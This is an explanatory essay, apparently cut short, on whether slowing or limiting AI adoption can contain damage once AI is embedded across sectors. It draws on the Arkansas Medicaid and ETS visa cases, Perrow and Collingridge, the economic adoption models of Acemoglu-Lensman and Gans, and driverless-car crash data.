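# Can AI Be Kept Slow or Limited Enough to Contain Damage Once Every Sector Depends on It?

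## What it means for AI to be embedded everywhere, and what could be slowed

An AI system is embedded in an organisation when removing it would interrupt routine work. Software that sets the amount of every benefit payment is embedded, because the payments stop when the software stops, but a chatbot that a clerk consults now and then is not. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes AI as increasingly embedded in digital, social and institutional infrastructure, and warns that local failures there may grow into structural ones.

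A failure in an embedded AI system can start with an ordinary human mistake, such as a wrong rule, bad data or a careless instruction. The system can apply that mistake to everyone it handles, and pass the results on to other systems, before anyone checks. Going slowly, or keeping AI out of some kinds of work, might keep the damage bearable, depending on how the damage arises and what exactly people slow down.

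### How one mistake travels

The state of Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) recounts the case from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive of harms involving AI. The algorithm used answers to a health questionnaire, and its code contained errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. A caseworker who misunderstands cerebral palsy makes mistakes only with her own clients, but the algorithm miscalculated hours for more than 19% of everyone in the scheme. Many people lost hours of care although their health had not changed since the year before. Despite their complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

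Before a repeated error is discovered, one organisation's wrong output often becomes another's input. A British case that Hoffmann also describes shows this better. The testing organisation ETS ran voice-recognition software over recordings of an English exam taken by immigrants, to find people who had sat it for someone else. Two staff members had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have raised doubts about the software, but the reviewers still classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid. ETS passed the list to the British government, which cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

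If the Arkansas mistake happened in a more connected state, the wrong number of hours would go straight into the home-care provider's scheduling program and the treasury's budget forecast, making both wrong too. An official who compared the three figures would find that they agreed.

Error amplification occurs when an AI system repeats or strengthens a human mistake, producing more or larger mistakes. A cascade occurs when a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. The amplification in Arkansas is documented, but the cascade I just described there is imaginary.

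The British case was a real cascade, but it had only one link, from exam office to government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses far larger disasters. It requires separate evidence for the first failure, its spread, the failure to intervene and the failure to recover. That rule suits small disasters too, so good evidence that software repeats mistakes does not show that the mistakes will spread.

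Neither system was close to being a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Hoffmann concludes from the database that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to model capability. The database relies on journalism, so it over-represents cases that make a good story, and most of its cases involve systems simpler than those offices are now adopting. Hoffmann's conclusion still gives reason to doubt that slowing the best models would have helped anyone in Arkansas.

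### Three speeds, and limits on scope

"Slowing AI down" can mean several things. One is slowing the pace of capability, which is how fast new models become more able. Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The pace of adoption is how fast organisations and sectors start using AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from the products built on them, such as an AI code editor. Early adoption comes after both, when individuals start making simple apps with those products.

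The pace of action is how fast a deployed system makes decisions or changes. Benefits software that recalculates ten thousand awards an hour has a higher pace of action than the same software limited to one thousand.

A limit on scope, unlike a limit on speed, restricts where an AI system may be used or what it may do without human approval. The ETS requirement that two people agree before a result became invalid was a limit of this kind. It failed, probably in part because of automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is.

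Slowing one of these doesn't necessarily slow the others. If every developer stopped training new models, banks and hospitals could keep installing existing ones, and capability might still improve. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect examples of gains that don't require a new underlying model. Some come from using more computing power on each answer, and one such technique let a small Qwen model match larger reasoning models. Others come from the tools around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

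The pace of adoption is also independent of the speed at which a system runs. A benefits office that waits five years to adopt AI can still run it at full speed from the first day. Capping each system's speed doesn't cap the total number of decisions either, since ten offices at a tenth of the speed make as many as one office at full speed. In practice, the different paces do affect one another, because a more capable model gives managers a reason to adopt sooner and to drop approval steps. But a policy aimed at one pace can succeed completely without changing the others.

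### The arithmetic of damage before detection

A simple product gives a first estimate of how much harm a faulty system does before someone halts it:

wrong decisions before a halt = error rate × decisions per hour × hours until stopped

A system that makes 10,000 decisions an hour and gets 1% of them wrong would make 7,200 wrong decisions in 72 hours, roughly a long weekend (0.01 × 10,000 × 72). Running it at a tenth of the speed would reduce that to 720. If it ran at full speed but someone caught the fault within an hour, it would make at most 100.

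On these numbers, quick detection works much better than slowness. To get down to 100 by slowness alone, the office would have to run at about 139 decisions an hour, and it would lose nearly all the correct decisions along with the wrong ones.

The figure of 720 also assumes that the fault comes to light after 72 hours whatever the speed. That is reasonable if an auditor checks every Monday, but not if the office reacts only once enough complaints have piled up. An office that reacts at the 7,200th wrong decision will, at a tenth of the speed, take thirty days to get there and do the same damage. A slower pace can also give a reviewer time to read individual decisions and stop the system sooner, so its value depends heavily on how people use the time.

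Real delays can be far longer than a weekend. ETS used its voice software for three years. A system that makes one wrong decision an hour makes about 26,000 in three years, which is more than three times the damage of the fast system above.

The formula leaves out severity, so a wrong late fee and a wrongful deportation each count as one error. It also leaves out how harm spreads. If an invalid exam result makes someone lose a visa and then a job, the formula still counts one wrong decision. It also omits the work of repair, since somebody must still find and reverse all 7,200 errors after the system is halted.

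The formula also treats each organisation as if it stood alone. In a monoculture, where many organisations rely on the same model or on models that behave alike, failures can be correlated, meaning that separate systems fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model whose biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. An applicant wrongly refused by one bank would normally try another, but that helps little if the second bank's software makes the same mistake.

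### Three older accounts of the problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, worried about the "hours until stopped" before AI was embedded in anything. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that even if people can always understand and criticise a machine in principle, they may manage it only after the machine has finished. He compared this to a driver who senses the danger only after the car has hit the wall. As a modern version, Hoffmann cites US road-safety investigators, who found many crashes in which driver-assistance software handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact.

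Wiener did not think an off switch solved this. He pointed to patients with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand even though their muscles may work perfectly, because they get no feedback about their body's position. An operator without timely information is in a similar state, and "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Wiener's other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by computing standards, but the owner is ruined because production outpaces news of the market. Slower production or faster news could close that gap. Wiener's evidence about learning machines was thin, chiefly draughts programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training, but his argument about time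 scales does not depend on how clever the machine is.

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how failures spread in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, traces the accident to four failures. The operators could easily have handled each one by itself, but together the failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made things worse by following their training, and over half of the core melted.

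Perrow held that such accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot follow. Tight coupling is a connection between systems so direct and fast that a failure passes across it before people have time to intervene. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot wait, their order is fixed and there is little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can retract a bad decision and find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is simple to understand but tightly coupled, since nobody can pause it once it starts to fail.

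Perrow's remedies were to make dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled, scale them back, or abandon them. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recommends building in modules so that a failure in one does not cascade through the rest.

The theory covers fewer accidents than people often suppose. Perrow attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima to avoidable management failures, and by his standard Arkansas was not a normal accident either. He also conceded that the year-2000 computer bug had shown the world to be less tightly coupled than many had thought. Widespread repairs beforehand prevented much of the trouble, and the failures that did occur stayed isolated. That is less reassuring about today's systems, which pass decisions to one another automatically. The ETS case shows a different gap in the theory. There was plenty of slack between the exam office and the deportations,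 but the failure still spread because the people in between did not use that slack.

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, asked why societies so often fail to fix a technology once they know what is wrong with it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma in which a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In his example, people could easily have changed the car's design and use in 1908, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol.

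A technology becomes expensive to change as other technologies come to depend on it, because changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For AI, this advice is about reversibility, the ability to stop using a system and return to another way of working without excessive expense or disruption.

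Croy reasonably objects that someone who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot tell how much to spend on making it easy to correct, since the mistakes may turn out to be trivial or rare. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated how little we can predict, since forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car. Embedded AI is probably closer to the 1990 case for familiar uses such as benefit calculations, where cases in Arkansas and elsewhere have already shown some of what goes wrong, but closer to the 1908 case for networks of AI agents that deal with one another.

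There are five views on what to do. Some people favor adopting AI gradually, starting where failure does the least harm and expanding its use with experience. Others favor adopting it early and concentrating on finding and correcting mistakes in use, arguing that many faults appear only then. A third group thinks both sides overrate the danger of haste, because laws, budgets and habits already slow most institutions down. A fourth would slow the most capable models themselves, to give safety research and government time to catch up. A fifth expects rivalry between companies and between countries to erode any limit that puts those who follow it at a disadvantage.

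## The case for adopting AI gradually, starting where failure does least harm

The case for adopting AI gradually is that if it turns out to do serious harm, a society that uses it in a few sectors will have less to undo than one that uses it everywhere. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model of this idea to calculate when each sector should switch. The model deals only with the pace of adoption and assumes that the technology improves at a steady rate whether or not anyone uses it. This is a simplification, because AI developers fund research partly from what customers spend.

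### How the model works

In the economists' model, each of the economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one. Both improve over time, but the new one improves faster. It may also turn out to have many harmful uses, a discovery the economists call a "disaster". Their examples include disinformation that harms democracy and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If it does, the sectors using the new technology should switch back to the old one, but some cannot and continue to do damage.

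As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming, just as someone waiting for a bus that doesn't appear grows more confident that the route has closed. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were, then μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) per year.

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

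αQN − QO > μλη × [ QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN) ]

The left side is what the sector gains each year by switching. The sector produces QO a year with the old technology and αQN with the new, where QO and QN are the quality of each technology and α measures how well the new one suits the sector.

The right side is the sector's expected yearly loss from exposure to a disaster. μλ is the chance that a disaster strikes in a given year, and η is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck. Its first term is the value of everything the old technology would have kept producing. Its second term is the value of all future damage minus what the stuck sector still produces, where δQN is the damage per year.

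The discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which people mark down future gains and losses, and gO and gN are the growth rates of the two technologies. If a yearly amount grows at rate g forever, dividing it by ρ − g gives its present value as a lump sum.

### Forty years to full adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper of the same title puts illustrative numbers into the formula, and the published version keeps them. The initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser misuse. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average (λ = 0.05), and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back (η = 0.5). Damages are spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good (α = 1 everywhere), the old one grows by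 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%.

The economists test two annual growth rates for the new technology, 2.6% and 3.8%. These correspond to the bottom and middle of a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, which predicted that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to US growth.

In year 30 of the slower case, a sector that would produce 100 a year with the old technology would produce about 120 with the new one, a gain of 20. If its damages would be twice its output, the expected loss from exposure is about 18 a year, so it should switch. If they would be three times its output, the expected loss is about 29, so it should wait.

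Applying the same test to every sector gives these shares:

| Year | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, growth of 2.6% | Sectors that should have switched, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

In the slower case, the first sector switches just after year 18 and the last just after year 43. In the faster case, adoption runs from about year 9 to year 59. Adoption accelerates because the damage society can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to the chance of disaster, so each halving of that chance allows more sectors to switch than the previous one. The working paper said this acceleration required the new technology to have a large enough growth advantage. The published version reverses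 the inequality to match the proof, so adoption accelerates when the advantage is below a limit that rises indefinitely. The correction does not change the adoption curves.

Danger doesn't explain all of the early delay. The two technologies are equally good in year 0, so switching gains nothing at first. If the new one were 50% better from the start and then grew at 2.6%, about 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately and all of them by year 29. Current AI systems already beat the old way of working by more than 50% in some jobs, so the first 18 years without adoption are not a good guide to what to do now.

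Under the formula, the sector where failure does least harm also shouldn't always go first, because being able to switch back can matter more. A sector that would do damage worth five times its output, but has only a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck, should switch after about 22 years. One that would do damage worth twice its output, with an even chance of getting stuck, should wait about 29 years.

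### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In the table, the better technology, which grows at 3.8%, deserves quicker adoption at first because it becomes worth having sooner. From about year 22, though, its adoption unexpectedly falls behind that of the slower-growing technology.

Damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, damage of 1 a year that grows forever at 2.6% has a present value of 71 (1 ÷ 0.014). If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500 (1 ÷ 0.002). Getting stuck with the faster-growing technology is therefore far worse, and the larger yearly gain from using it doesn't make up the difference. Society also loses less by starting a few years later, because when growth is close to the discount rate, benefits in the distant future count for nearly as much as benefits today. As growth approaches 4%, the optimal level of adoption falls to zero.

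This result holds only if the damage would exceed what the sector produces with the new technology. If the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual. Such sectors also start adopting much earlier, in about the ninth year if damages are half of a sector's output and growth is 2.6%. Most ordinary failures of embedded AI probably fall into this category. A benefits office that miscalculates a fifth of its awards does real harm, but the harm is unlikely to exceed the value of everything the office does.

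The result also depends on damage increasing with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) models the alternative, in which a disaster does the same damage however capable the technology is. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption at either growth rate is much quicker than in the main model. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of the feared harms of generative AI do increase with capability, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. This is plausible for persuasion and cyberattacks, but less so for wrong rules and bad data, where Hoffmann's review of recorded incidents found only a weak relation between capability and the risk of harm.

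### Why firms adopt too early and in the wrong order

Each firm decides for itself when to adopt AI. In the model, it applies the same test as society would, but counts only the damage it would bear itself. If a failure would do 2 units of damage to the firm and another 2 to everyone else, the firm counts 2 where society would count 4. Because it leaves out part of the expected loss, it adopts AI too soon.

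When firms bear only part of the damage AI does, they can adopt it much faster than they should. As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage a firm bears is the square root of the damage to society, both measured in multiples of output. A sector that would do damage of four times its output would then bear damage of twice its output. With growth of 2.6%, 92% of sectors would have switched to AI by year 30, when only 29% should have. Adoption would be complete in year 31 instead of year 43. The square root is only an assumption, and nobody has measured what share of AI's harms falls on the firms that use it.

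Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order, because the sectors that would do the most harm with it are not always the ones that would suffer most from that harm. The economists' example is AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Such a platform would be among the first to adopt AI when it should be among the last. A manufacturer whose faulty AI would mostly ruin its own products has a strong reason to be careful, even though it poses much less danger to society.

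Firms in the model give up a new technology after a disaster more readily than many real firms would. They always return to the old one if they can, because the economists assume that each firm's own damage would be at least as large as its output. A firm that bore only a small part of the harm might keep using the new technology even when it was free to stop. The economists note that the outcome would then be even worse.

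### What taxes and a sandbox would do

A government could correct the firms' calculation by charging for use of the new technology before any disaster. The right tax for a sector is the expected damage that its firms leave out:

tax per year = μλη × (δ − γ)QN/(ρ − gN)

Here γ is the part of the damage that the firm bears, measured in the same way as δ. Suppose damages would be four times output and the firm would bear half of them. In the slower case, the tax would start at 71% of what the sector could produce with the new technology, which would work much like a ban, and fall to 19% by year 30. The tax falls as confidence grows, and it is higher in sectors that would find it harder to switch back.

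If the government could set such a tax for each sector, it could reproduce the optimal dates exactly, but it would need detailed knowledge of every sector's damages. A single tax for all sectors requires less information. It can delay adoption everywhere, but it cannot change the order in which firms want to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman show in an appendix that when the most harmful sectors bear the least of the harm, the best single tax stops every sector from adopting until a certain date and then lets them all adopt at once. Society would lose years of benefits in the safe sectors and then face the risks of all the dangerous ones at the same time.

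For that situation the economists propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors whose potential damages are below a threshold may adopt AI freely and the rest must wait until a set date. This temporary limit on scope can correct the order of adoption because it targets harm to society directly. They prove that if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some sandbox is always better than leaving firms alone, though they don't prove this for any particular sandbox. If the threshold is too low or the wait too long, sectors lose benefits that were worth the risk.

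Regulators would still need a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable, and point to the European Union's proposed AI Act, which set different rules for "high risk" uses such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. But regulators would have to rank the sectors early, when people know least about the harms, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. Rules for whole sectors are also coarse. A hospital may use AI both to book appointments and to choose drug doses, and a single rule for "medicine" will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

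*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that corrective taxes also fall short of the best outcome because developers differ in how dangerous they think their systems are, and a regulator cannot observe those beliefs. The sandbox it proposes is a test stage. The regulator first decides whether a system may go straight to release or must go through trials, then uses the trial results to approve or withdraw it.

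### How much depends on the premises

Gradual adoption remains optimal in the model when sectors differ in their gains, damages and chances of getting stuck. But the figure of 40 years depends heavily on the inputs, several of which are close to guesses.

The model's 20% chance of disaster comes from doubling experts' answers to a question about existential risk, which doesn't measure how likely AI is to be widely misused. With growth of 2.6%, full adoption should take about 32 years if the initial chance is 10%, and about 64 years if it is 50%. The model also assumes that people know the true odds at the start and how quickly a coming disaster would arrive. People who disagreed about either number would draw different conclusions from the same decade without a disaster.

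Growth matters even more, because the formula works only when the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate of 4%. Above that rate, the present values become infinite. Some growth forecasts are below 4%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, and the economists expected 3.5% if AI progress were rapid. Those figures are close to the model's two cases.

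In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote AI insiders who predict far faster growth, at 10% to 30% a year or higher. Moll and Imas think such rates are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but even the 4% to 5% they consider a more reasonable baseline is too fast for the formula. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out scenarios for 2030 that range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to total growth of 15% a year, without assigning probabilities.

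The model can handle a few years of rapid growth, because its sums become infinite only if growth stays above the discount rate forever. People who expected lasting growth of 5% would probably also demand higher interest rates, which would justify a higher discount rate. With growth of 5% and a discount rate of 7%, full adoption should take about 20 years. So the advice to adopt a fast-growing technology very slowly depends heavily on how close its growth is to the discount rate, and there isn't much evidence that the two are as close as the 3.8% case assumes.

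Very slow growth also delays adoption, because there is little to gain. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. If the new technology's advantage stayed that small, the first sector should not switch until about year 45.

The model's planner is also risk-neutral, meaning that a loss of 100 matters as much as a gain of 100, however poor people have become. That is hard to accept when the losses are so large. If a disaster struck after full adoption, half of all sectors would be stuck, doing damage that averaged three times their output, and the total would exceed everything the economy produced. Most people would give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of that, so a planner with a more realistic attitude to risk would probably wait longer. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge the economist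 Charles Jones's finding that risk aversion strongly affects the trade-off between growth and danger.

The model assumes that damage does not spread between sectors, which is a serious omission for embedded AI. Each sector's damage depends only on whether that sector has switched, and the total is a simple sum, so mistakes in a harmless sector cannot cause damage in a dangerous one. Sectors in the model also get stuck independently, whereas a real hospital that wanted to abandon AI might find that its suppliers and insurers no longer worked without it. And in the model, a sector that adopted AI last month is as likely to be stuck as one that adopted it decades ago. If dependence builds up with use and spreads between sectors, the model understates the danger of the later stages of adoption, and the decision about when a sector adopts AI should take into account what relies on that sector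 as well as the harm it does directly.

Finally, Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn about danger merely by waiting. A coming disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a paper on capping how fast a technology may expand, contrasts learning by waiting with learning by doing.

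Almost all of the adoption in the table comes from this learning. If the chance of a disaster stayed at its initial 1% a year, only about 1% of sectors should have switched by year 40 in the slower case, instead of 78%. If learning were faster, so that a coming disaster became apparent after five years on average instead of 20, full adoption should take about 21 years, less than half as long.

But years without reported harm are evidence of safety only if people would have noticed the harm. Before the Arkansas lawsuit, anyone who judged the home-care algorithm by such years would have grown more confident in it, even though it was faulty. Some faults may not appear until people use a system at scale. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors could teach people about misuse or safe use, but leave that possibility to future work. *How learning about harms impacts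 the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) examines it and finds that when regulators learn about harms from real use, there is generally a stronger case for adopting faster.

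## The case for adopting early and correcting mistakes in use

The case for adopting AI early is that some of its harms appear only when people use it, so a society that waits gives up the benefits and learns little. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes this argument in reply to Acemoglu and Lensman and to a 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. He accepts that AI may do harm but disagrees about how people would find out.

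In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, learning about harm doesn't require real use. Gans calls this "lab learning", because it assumes that testers can discover harm before a system reaches the market. That assumption is reasonable for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests, but less so where people change their behaviour in response to AI. Tests can then hold back harmless systems as well as let harmful ones through. A short trial in a school might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess and reduces their motivation, but end too early to show the personalised teaching that develops later. A trial of a social media algorithm might find nothing wrong, even though the algorithm would change how people behave once everyone used it.

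### What early adoption is worth

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a society decides how widely to use AI, from none of its possible uses to all of them. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period. If AI is harmful, full use also does damage of 4, for a net loss of 3. The chance that AI is harmful is µ. A gain in the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the same gain in the first.

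People learn more about whether AI is harmful when they use it more widely. If AI is harmful and society adopts it for 30% of uses, the harm has a 30% chance of coming to light by the end of the first period, compared with 100% under full adoption.

If people learned nothing from use, society should adopt AI only when the benefit of 1 exceeds the expected damage of 4µ, which means a chance of harm below 25%. Learning raises that limit if society can drop a harmful AI without further loss. Full adoption then yields 1 − 4µ on average in the first period. In the second period, society either keeps a harmless AI and gains 1, or abandons a harmful one and gets 0:

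value of full adoption now = 1 − 4µ + 0.9(1 − µ) = 1.9 − 4.9µ

This is positive when the chance of harm is below about 39% (1.9 ÷ 4.9). At 30%, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second, because by then it knows whether to continue.

With benefit b, damage d and discount factor δ, the limit is (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb). Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 61%. This appears to be an error, because the value of adopting at 61% is −1.1.

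The limit is much lower if society cannot undo what it has adopted. Suppose it starts with a share x of uses. If harm comes to light, that share goes on doing damage in the second period. If no harm comes to light, society adopts AI fully, sometimes wrongly:

value of starting with x = x(1 − 4µ) + 0.9[(1 − µ) − 3µ(1 − x) − 3µx²]

The bracket adds the second-period results for three cases: AI is harmless, AI is harmful but nobody has noticed, and people have noticed the harm but are stuck with the share x. The best starting share is (1 − 1.3µ) ÷ 5.4µ, or 100% if the formula gives more. Starting with full adoption is best only if the chance of harm is at most about 15% (1 ÷ 6.7). Between about 15% and 29%, society should start with a smaller share, and above that it should not start at all. The draft gives a different formula for partial adoption, but that formula does not maximise the draft's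 own payoff.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if use teaches nothing | If society can undo it | If society cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The risk of being unable to undo adoption makes an optimistic society more careful. At a 20% chance of harm, it should keep AI out of almost a third of uses. A pessimistic society may still want to adopt some AI. At a 27% chance of harm, it would refuse AI if it had nothing to learn, but it should try AI in 45% of uses to find out whether it is harmful, even though it can never undo that adoption.

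### How much use it takes to notice a fault

The strength of this case depends on how well people can learn about a system in other ways. At a 30% chance of harm, full and reversible adoption is worth 0.43. Waiting one period while testers examine the system is worth more than that only if they would catch a harmful system at least three times in four. At a 20% chance of harm, adopting at once is worth 0.92, while waiting is worth 0.72 even with perfect testing, because losing a period of use lowers the expected value more than the risk of harm does.

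The model also assumes that a trial covering 5% of uses has only a 5% chance of revealing harm. Because small trials teach so little, the best choice when adoption is reversible is always to adopt AI for every use or for none. Outside the model, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) more cautiously recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and making adoption easier to reverse through reforms.

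For common errors, the commentary is more convincing than the model. The Arkansas home-care algorithm had an error rate of about 19%, so a careful check of 20 random cases would have had a 98.5% chance of finding at least one error. Full adoption alone didn't reveal the errors because Arkansas lacked a check on the results, which more users would not have provided.

Small trials usually miss rare faults. If an error affects one case in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 cases has about a 2% chance of including it. Faults that arise when many systems interact may not occur in a small trial at all. Gans is probably right that people learn about both kinds of fault mainly through use at scale, but someone still has to recognise the harm. If full adoption revealed a harmful AI only half the time, the limit for reversible adoption would fall from 39% to about 30%.

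Gans notes that when one country adopts AI, others can learn from what happens there, which tends to leave the world with too little experimentation. For a single country, though, this is a reason to wait. A cautious government can get much of the information from a neighbour that has already adopted AI, without taking on the same risk, as long as their institutions are similar enough for the lessons to apply.

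Safeguards that limit the damage make early adoption safer, but in the model they also make learning from it less valuable. At a 20% chance of harm, the ability to learn and withdraw adds 0.54 to the value of full adoption if the damage would be 4, but only 0.18 if safeguards have cut it to 2. Gans also wants governments to fund alternative designs that the market neglects, so there is something to switch to if the dominant kind of AI proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped which reactors the industry later built.

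### What waiting costs on the road

Delay also harms people directly, since they go without whatever good the technology would have done. Self-driving cars are an unusually clear example because researchers can count their crashes and compare them with those of human drivers.

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy institute, compares two modelled scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020, when the cars are only 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve with experience, becoming about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. Buyers adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

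The difference of about half a million lives depends on the chosen dates and rates of improvement, so Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of them. Kalra still thought the right moment was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company and said that he had no influence on the work.

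Nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Driverless cars instead reached the public mainly as taxis, run by companies that expanded from city to city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest of these services for which there are good figures. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage figures, and its results point in the same direction.

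Researchers outside the company have reached similar results at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) matched federal reports on automated vehicles with state records of police-reported crashes and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they also found 81% fewer injury crashes, based on 736 reports from July 2021 to December 2024.

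Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, people who drove themselves instead of riding with Waymo would have about 310 more injury crashes every 100 million miles. Waymo's cars also had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58.

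These comparisons have limits. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the company has to estimate how many minor injuries human drivers never report. Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. It also reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Most of that rise is to be expected from a growing fleet. More than 80% of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026 caused no apparent injury.

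The results make a strong case against holding back the cars that exist now. They are weaker evidence about RAND's early-launch scenario, in which anyone could buy a self-driving car when it was barely better than a human driver. Waymo expanded gradually, and its published record shows its cars to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers, so nobody knows what a mass launch of barely better cars would have done. But if regulators had demanded proof of near-perfection before allowing any driverless miles, companies could not have gathered this evidence.

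Mistakes are easier to track in driverless cars than in an office that uses AI to assess benefits. A crash is visible, companies must report it to a federal regulator, and it can be compared with the record of human drivers. Even so, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Few offices have a system as good for counting wrongful refusals, and until they do, they will find it hard to correct mistakes in use.

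### When the repair causes the failure

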